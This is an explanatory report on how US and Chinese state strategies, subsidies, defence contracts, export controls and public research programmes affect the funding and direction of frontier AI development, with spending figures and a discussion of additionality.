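# How government subsidies, defence contracts and national security strategy shape frontier AI in the United States and China

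## What frontier AI costs and who pays for it

The governments of the United States and China see the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and both try to influence the companies that develop it. They issue security strategies, fund research, subsidise chip factories and data centres, take shares in firms, buy AI for their armed forces and restrict trade. Private companies still pay most of the cost of the leading models in both countries. The baseline for judging what a public measure achieves is what those companies would spend without help from any government.

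A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to the best American models in early 2025 but would not count as a frontier model now. American developers mostly keep their best models on their own or rented machines and sell access to them. Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) anyone can download and run.

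### What a developer pays for

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) lists computing power, data, chip manufacturing, energy, cloud capacity and technical talent as the inputs on which advanced AI depends. Computing power, or compute, is the input that makes it so expensive. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to train a model, and then more compute every time someone uses it.

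According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Developers accept this growth because larger training runs have generally produced better models, so a company that holds back can expect to fall behind.

Most of the money goes into data centres and their contents, such as the AI chips, networking cables and backup generators mentioned in Day and Bang's *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (2026). Builders measure data centres by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. One gigawatt of AI data centre capacity in China costs an estimated 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) up front, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok'un sahibi ByteDance'tan Çin'de dev yatırım*. The same article describes a 600-megawatt site planned by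 the Chinese social network RedNote, with a budget of about 15 billion yuan excluding chips, or about 25 billion yuan per gigawatt. The two figures come from different projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chips account for around four fifths of the cost.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reaches a similar price by a different method. It projects that, if past growth continues, the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. That is about $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt.

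Running a popular model is also expensive, because most users pay nothing. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users had a paid subscription in 2025, and that OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year answering the others. Salaries for researchers and engineers are an additional cost.

OpenAI rents most of its compute from the cloud companies Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners* by the research group Epoch AI. The cloud company pays for the building and the chips, and the developer pays rent out of its revenue and its investors' money. Some of those investors are the same cloud companies. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* describes a loop in which a cloud company funds a developer, the developer spends the money on cloud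 services, and the extra cloud revenue helps justify the next data centre.

### Who pays in the United States

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) account for most of the American capital spending, which is what companies pay for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The table shows The Decoder's figures for 2025 alongside the companies' own forecasts for 2026, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

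| Company | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | 2026 forecast in January ($bn) | 2026 forecast in October ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 65 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 71 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 360 | over 640 | 720–740 |

The 2025 total is probably too low. In February 2026, Day and Bang described a forecast of about $650 billion as a 60 percent increase, which implies roughly $406 billion for 2025. Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, is a likely reason for the difference. With either 2025 total, the four companies will have nearly or more than doubled their spending in a year. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

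Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts spending by five companies at $828 billion, including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. By comparison, the United States is spending about $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. All five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on investment than their operations brought in and had to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

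These totals cover more than frontier models. Google and Meta also use AI chips to rank adverts and posts, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of ordinary customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The totals do show how much private money is available for frontier AI, and how quickly the owners of the compute could shift more of it to that work.

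Revenue has begun to cover a significant share of the cost. 张 reports Epoch AI's estimates that, in September 2026, annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

### Who pays in China

The most important Chinese companies here are ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider; and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. ByteDance spends the most. It was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026*.

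Alibaba has promised more than 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. It spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Together, that is about $18 billion, nearly a third of the three-year promise. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the third quarter, 54 percent more than in the second, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*.

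Estimates of the Chinese total for 2026 differ. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected about $100 billion from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. The rating agency Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). The companies' later results fit the higher range better. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $38 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026. If ByteDance reaches its $70 billion, the three companies' total will exceed $100 billion, even without Baidu or the rest of Alibaba's and Tencent's spending for the year. American companies would then outspend Chinese ones by about five to one.

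Chinese model revenue is even smaller in proportion. Epoch AI's September estimates are about $4 billion a year for ByteDance and $2.4 billion for Alibaba. For the specialised model developers, they are $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Together the six earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although the ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of model access and exclude other AI business. Alibaba's division for models and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan.

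Chinese companies also find it harder to raise money than American firms, which Moody's noted have higher share prices and access to deeper bond markets. The Chinese state fills part of the gap. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions supplied about 25 percent of direct investment in China's AI industry in 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). In chips and servers, state investors supplied 47 percent and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14 percent. The state's share is thus highest in hardware, while the companies that train models rely more on their own profits and on private investors.

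### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest models sold to the public are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, all from American companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. They include Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models.

The size of the lag depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of under 3 percent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) compares this gap with an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American lead is about six and a half months. A joint US-UK assessment also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed well below the newest American models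 on cyber tasks. Arena voters reward pleasant answers to everyday questions, so the estimate in months is the better guide to difficult work.

The institute estimated that American developers had about 16 times as much training compute as their Chinese rivals and calculated that this alone would give them a 13-month lead. By its estimate, Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On this account, a government might change the gap by influencing who gets the chips and how well American companies guard their models. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* had put the lag at three to six months. The two estimates use different benchmarks, so they cannot prove that the gap has widened, but they give no sign that it is closing.

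The difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's data.

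Those shares describe where the chips went. Counting by owner gives a similar number. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of that hardware is outside the United States.

China's total computing power is uncertain because part of it is hidden. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Its median estimate is that 660,000 units had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million units, including smuggled chips and foreign machines that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk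 was confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten.

China's shortfall in AI compute seems to come from its chips rather than from a lack of buildings or electricity. The International Energy Agency counted 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China at the end of 2025, and 52 in the United States. China thus had more than half the American capacity but about a seventh of the AI compute. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because ordinary servers fill part of the space in both countries. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese-made AI chips deliver 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones, and that a unit of computing power costs two to four times as much to install with them. Spending totals therefore overstate how much compute China gets from Chinese chips.

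### How a state can act on developers

Governments have several routes to the companies in this market:

- A security strategy can make AI a national priority and direct ministries, agencies and state-owned firms to act on it.
- Public research money pays universities and state laboratories, whose results and graduates then benefit companies.
- Subsidies make chips, data centres and electricity cheaper. A subsidy is any public measure that lowers a firm's costs or risks, so the term covers tax relief, cheap loans and cheap power as well as grants.
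- Shareholdings give a firm capital and give the state a voice in its decisions. In China, government guidance funds combine public and private money and invest about $16 billion a year in companies with some link to AI, by Recorded Future's estimate.
- Military contracts bring developers revenue and a reason to build what the armed forces want.
- Trade restrictions, such as export controls on chips, decide which foreign companies can buy the best hardware.

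### Additionality, and three different effects

A government may pay for activity that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the share that would not have happened without public support. Suppose a firm plans to build eight data centres, but builds ten after the government offers $100 million for each one. The government spends $1 billion on all ten, but only two are additional. Additionality is therefore 20 percent, and the government has spent $500 million per extra data centre, five times the amount it offered for each.

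Once a subsidy exists, nobody can observe what the firm would have built without it, and the firm has every reason to claim it would have built less. Researchers have to infer this from similar firms that received no subsidy, or from what the same firm did before. That is unusually hard for frontier AI because private plans change so quickly. The four big American companies raised their combined spending forecast for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and October. The federal government's entire budget for AI and information technology research in fiscal year 2025 was $11.2 billion. An error of less than 2 percent in estimating what the companies would have spent anyway would hide an $11.2 billion effect.

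The answer can also depend on whether one counts the firm's compute or the country's. If chips are scarce, the firm in the example may fill its two extra data centres by outbidding a domestic competitor, which raises its own compute but leaves the country's unchanged.

Government support may change the direction or location of AI development without changing its pace. Pace is how soon a given capability arrives. Direction is what developers build and how they release it, including whether they favour military uses or design their models for domestic chips. Location is which country has the data centres, companies and skilled people. Cheap electricity in one province may attract a data centre that the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, which changes only the location. A defence contract may move engineers to military planning software without speeding up the next model.

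One measure can have more than one of these effects at once. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that changing government policies on compute around the world might lead the company to cut its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment, as 饶 reported. A cut would slow Alibaba's own work. If its customers then rented machines from a competitor abroad, the policies would also move AI computing to another country, with little effect on the world's total.

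## How national security strategies become orders and budgets

A security strategy affects AI developers only after several steps. Officials describe a threat, and political leaders set a goal in response. Agencies then receive tasks and deadlines, and somebody has to pay for the tasks or exempt developers from rules that slow them down. An American president can give agencies orders and relax many rules without Congress, but only Congress can approve new money. In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the goals, and ministries and local governments decide much of the spending.

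### American strategies from 2021 to 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. It asked Congress to support American chip factories and to double federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. Congress funded the chip factories in 2022, but research funding stayed far below the target. In fiscal year 2025, the whole federal budget for AI and information technology research was $11.2 billion, about a third of the commission's 2026 target for non-defence AI alone.

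President Joe Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to watch for foreign threats to the chip supply chain. He also made an institute in the Commerce Department responsible for testing new models with their developers' consent. The memorandum set many deadlines but had no budget of its own.

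It also had a weak foundation, because Biden had commissioned it through an executive order that his successor could cancel. Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and write a new action plan, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law.

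The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. Trump signed three executive orders at the same time, which HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes. They promoted exports of American AI, barred what the administration considers ideological bias from the government's AI tools, and sped up the construction of data centres. The data-centre order relied partly on exemptions from environmental review, which can reach developers quickly because they need no vote in Congress.

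### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The US defence department, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited both Trump's January 2025 order and the action plan, and then gave the armed forces specific tasks:

- Seven "pace-setting projects" must each have a single leader, report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. One of them develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and choose targets. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.
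- Suppliers' newest models must be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they buy models.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, so that a developer's own usage policy cannot rule out a lawful military application.
- A new board must meet every month to remove obstacles, and may waive any requirement that is not written into law.

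Hegseth also carried over the July 2025 policy on ideological bias, ordering benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models within 90 days. The Department of the Air Force issued its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under the authority of the Pentagon's plan.

Most of these tasks affect the direction of AI development. A company that wants military customers has to accept the contract terms and prepare its newest models for government systems. The 30-day rule rewards developers for delivering new models to the armed forces quickly, rather than helping them invent better ones.

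### Tracing the instruction to invest in computing

Hegseth's instruction on compute is the easiest to trace in the budget. He promised that the Pentagon would invest "substantial resources" in access to AI computing, from data centres to equipment in the field. He pointed to existing programmes, a budget reserve and the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 law that gave defence roughly $150 billion extra, for immediate funds. He also wanted to make use of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies were investing.

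A much larger request followed for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* quotes the Pentagon describing its AI spending plans as consistent with the action plan. Through the computing project, called AI Arsenal, officials want to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with a single, planned portfolio and to use the government's buying power, DefenseScoop reported.

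The $46 billion is about four times the federal research budget for AI and information technology, but only about 6 percent of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies expect to invest in 2026. A separate line in the Pentagon's procurement budget contains $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. This sum may overlap with the $46 billion, so adding the two could count some money twice.

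The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package for reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. This was risky and has so far failed. The House of Representatives passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, and the Senate stalled, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Pentagon officials admitted they might have to move some priorities into ordinary spending bills or postpone them until fiscal year 2028.

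Appropriators in both chambers disliked the method. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warned that one-off payments could not produce lasting progress on their own. The Senate committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the wider request into regular appropriations, including money for missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that in mid-October Congress had still not passed a final 2027 spending bill and the government was running on stopgap funding.

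On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was no longer considering reconciliation for next year but still wanted the full $1.5 trillion for defence through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The $46 billion was therefore still a request eleven months after Hegseth's instruction. The Pentagon can still rent computing or buy some with its existing funds, but it cannot build as much as it planned.

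### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which covers the same technologies. Hindustan Times reproduces the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The renaming itself does not give developers money or an exemption.

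Two other measures from the same week matter more. Six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

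The task force has 120 days to write a report, so it is due around the start of February 2027. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times reported that the members are also considering whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches. For now they are leaving most risk management to industry, and the testing of models before release under a June 2026 order is also voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, which Biden's 2024 memorandum also lacked.

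The first practical result came on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Justice Department has also set up its own AI task force, partly to serve as Clayton's point of contact in the department (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). So far these efforts have produced meetings, deadlines and voluntary promises, and a budget or a binding rule would need further action.

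### China's plans from 2017 to 2026

China's central government, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set an industrial target for each of three deadlines. In the table, the "core" industry means companies that make AI products, and related industries are those that use them.

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
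| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs and lead in some areas | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up an office with other ministries to carry out the plan. In November 2017 the ministry chose companies to lead national platforms: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The plan also called for closer exchange between civilian and military AI, under the policy of military-civil fusion.

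By April 2025 China's leaders were putting more weight on independence from foreign suppliers. Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, that China should pursue self-reliance in AI and concentrate on problems such as advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted research to serve practical applications, and listed taxes, public spending and government procurement among the ways to support AI. By then, American export controls had restricted China's access to advanced chips for two and a half years.

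In August 2025 the State Council gave ministries and provinces AI Plus, a programme for using AI. The target is for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of users in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These areas include science, industry, consumer services and government. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, coordinates the work. The programme promises more financial support but contains no total budget.

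The five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes both goals part of general economic policy. In its proposals of October 2025, the party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies including chips. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the plan in March 2026. Local officials use such a plan to judge which projects their superiors will reward, even when it contains no money for those projects.

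### Tracing the instruction to fund a national AI project

One instruction in the 2017 plan did lead to a clear budget line. The State Council called for a major national research project on AI, supported by existing programmes. The Ministry of Science and Technology invited the first applications in October 2018 and set aside about 870 million yuan (about $125 million at the time) for work on basic theory, widely useful technologies and AI chips.

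China therefore moved from strategy to research grants in about 15 months, without the kind of public fight over funding that stopped AI Arsenal. The grants equalled only about 0.6 percent of the plan's 2020 target for the core AI industry. Local governments promised far more, so the central budget is a poor guide to how much funding a Chinese strategy can prompt. In May 2018 Tianjin alone announced a 100 billion yuan fund for AI, over a hundred times the first round of national grants. An announced fund may never raise or spend its full amount, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

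### Being first and being self-reliant

American officials talk about AI mainly as a contest. Trump's stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, and he told executives in September that the country had a very big lead and would keep it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Chinese plans also aim for leadership, but their most specific targets are for the size of industries and the spread of AI through the economy.

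The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found in *Full Stack* (2025) that Beijing was more concerned with industrial use and resilience than with a race to general AI, meaning a system that can match people at most mental work. The AI Plus targets fit that reading, because a government could meet them with models somewhat behind the frontier. The emphasis on Chinese-made chips also fits, because switching to them can slow a developer in the short run, and a government focused only on being first would be reluctant to accept that delay.

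There is also evidence against RAND's conclusion. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to a term that translates as either "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek describes general AI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has set out a path to AI that exceeds human abilities. Chinese leaders could also change course without announcing it. RAND's conclusion is best read as a description of where the state puts its effort, and Chinese companies could still be racing.

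The difference is also smaller in practice than in speeches. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's largest project by number of users, is about adopting AI, and the American action plan covers the use of AI across the economy. But Washington still focuses mainly on the pace of AI, while Beijing focuses more on its direction. Both governments care about location. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Such a statement has no legal force until an agency or Congress turns it into a rule.

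### The argument that falling behind is the greater danger

Clayton has given the clearest recent version of the case for racing. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that a country in second place faces more danger from its adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet, and that the leader is better able to deal with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the American lead was the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

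The argument has some force, because whoever first builds a model that can find serious software flaws can repair important systems before others have the same ability. But the Institute for Progress estimates the lead at six and a half months, which is not long for repairing a country's software. Developers who spend those months rushing to build the next model give up part of the advantage.

In his strategy, Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. If a military rival is close behind, his judgement may be right for some uses, such as defending networks. It is much harder to justify for a system that helps choose targets, because a mistake can kill the wrong people.

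The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, questions who benefits from talk of a race. In *Artificial Power* (2025) and earlier work, it argues that companies first used the threat from China to resist regulation and now also use it to seek public support. For example, in its March 2025 advice to the White House on the action plan, OpenAI warned that America could lose the race if its developers could not train on copyrighted material, and asked for protection from state AI laws. The final plan did not address copyright but recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

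Industry also helped to write the official account of the threat. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 2021 commission, whose members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Only a few companies had much experience of building advanced AI, so the commission would have known less without them. The members' commercial interests are a reason to check their claims about China's progress against independent measurements, but they do not make the commission's warning false. Members of Congress, who do not sell frontier models, also regard China as a serious military threat.

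AI Now's objection is stronger when applied to the remedy, public subsidies. Even if falling to second place would be dangerous, developers may not need public help to stay first. Private spending is already so high that a subsidy makes the country safer only if it pays for something that companies would not fund themselves. Computing that the military owns and can use for secret work might qualify, because commercial data centres do not automatically provide it.

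The goal of staying ahead does not determine what a government should do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line, and each can argue that his approach would keep the United States ahead. Trump said in November that he would sell only "older chips", then added that China would make its own if it could not buy any.

### Whether each government answers the other's moves

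The two countries' strategies seldom cite each other's plans, as they might be expected to do in a simple race. The 2021 American commission discussed China at length, and the 2025 action plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and testing Chinese models for censorship. The Senate committee names China first among the adversaries it cites as reasons for its defence budget. But the public text of the Pentagon's AI strategy refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and Trump's statement of purpose in the September 2026 order mentions no rival.

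Chinese planners are even less direct. The 2017 plan says that the major developed countries treat AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, but it does not name the United States. One of the events that prompted the plan was the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over a champion of the board game Go. Paul Mozur reported in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) that two professors who had advised the Chinese government described AlphaGo's effect on politicians there.

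The Politburo's push for self-reliance in 2025 looks more like a response to American export controls, which had made it a problem to depend on foreign chips, and Xi singled out chips. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before those controls, so they probably strengthened an existing aim. Timing alone is weaker evidence of a response. China published an action plan for global AI governance three days after the American plan of July 2025, but at an annual conference in Shanghai whose date was already fixed.

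In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed that a person should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. Bessent added that this would not affect the two countries' competition for the lead in AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but neither government has published their content or a date for negotiating them.

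## Public research programmes and state laboratories

Governments were paying for AI research decades before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek existed. Public grants fund early ideas that are too uncertain for most companies, and support doctoral students whom companies later hire. They also pay for shared computers for academics' experiments. Much of the benefit is a spillover, meaning that it goes to organisations other than the one that did the research, because anyone can use a published idea.

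### How American public research reached today's models

The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began making large grants to a few universities in the early 1960s. The computer scientists it supported at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon trained many of the first AI specialists. The agency cut this funding in the 1970s, after several projects produced disappointing results and Congress demanded a clearer military purpose for defence research.

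In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years. Its managers wanted chips, computers and AI software to advance together and produce a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. The software fell well short of the plan, and by the end of the decade DARPA had shifted its focus to faster computers. Some of the research continued after the programme. By 1989, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, which had worked on the vehicle, were steering a van with a small neural network.

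A later DARPA grant had a more direct effect on frontier AI. In the early 2000s Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, developed Brook, a language for running general calculations on graphics chips. DARPA, the Department of Energy and several chip companies supported the work. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and introduced CUDA, its own software for the same purpose, two years later. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia graphics chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success persuaded large companies to invest in neural networks.

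The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic science, supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning for many years. Barto developed this method of training by trial and reward with Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach frontier models to write software and solve mathematical problems.

These success stories were chosen in hindsight, so they cannot be used to work out the average return on public research, which economists have tried to estimate. The benefits can also cross borders easily. The Toronto group relied on Canadian public funding, but Google bought its start-up in 2013. By the time Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, companies were already paying for much of the basic research themselves.

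### The Genesis Mission

The largest current American programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it because its 17 national laboratories already run some of the world's most powerful scientific computers. The aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models. In July the Department of Energy (2026) had counted just over $800 million.

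*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft's promised $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Credits can cost a company less than their face value, and they get scientists used to its products. The $60 million is less than 0.04 percent of Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026.

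Most of the research money goes to universities and national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first 278 awards, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. Companies more often joined as partners, and 157 companies take part in some role. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build and run nuclear plants.

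By November the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Twelve larger projects share $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. In one of them, Fermilab, a physics laboratory, hopes to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes. In another, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion device. Such work applies AI to particular sciences, so it affects the direction of AI more than the pace of progress in general-purpose models.

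Frontier developers still have reasons to join the mission, which gives them expert users and difficult problems on which to test their models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government may use them. The laboratories have also prepared hundreds of scientific datasets for AI, which could eventually help developers improve their models' scientific abilities.

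The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. FedScoop reports that a Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so the laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

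The source of the mission's existing money is also disputed. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The source matters because moving a grant from ordinary physics to AI-assisted physics changes what scientists do but doesn't increase the total amount of research.

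### The National AI Research Resource and the science budget

Few university researchers can afford the computers needed to study large models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives them access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). According to NSF figures, it has since supported over 800 projects, and more than 25 private and nonprofit partners have joined.

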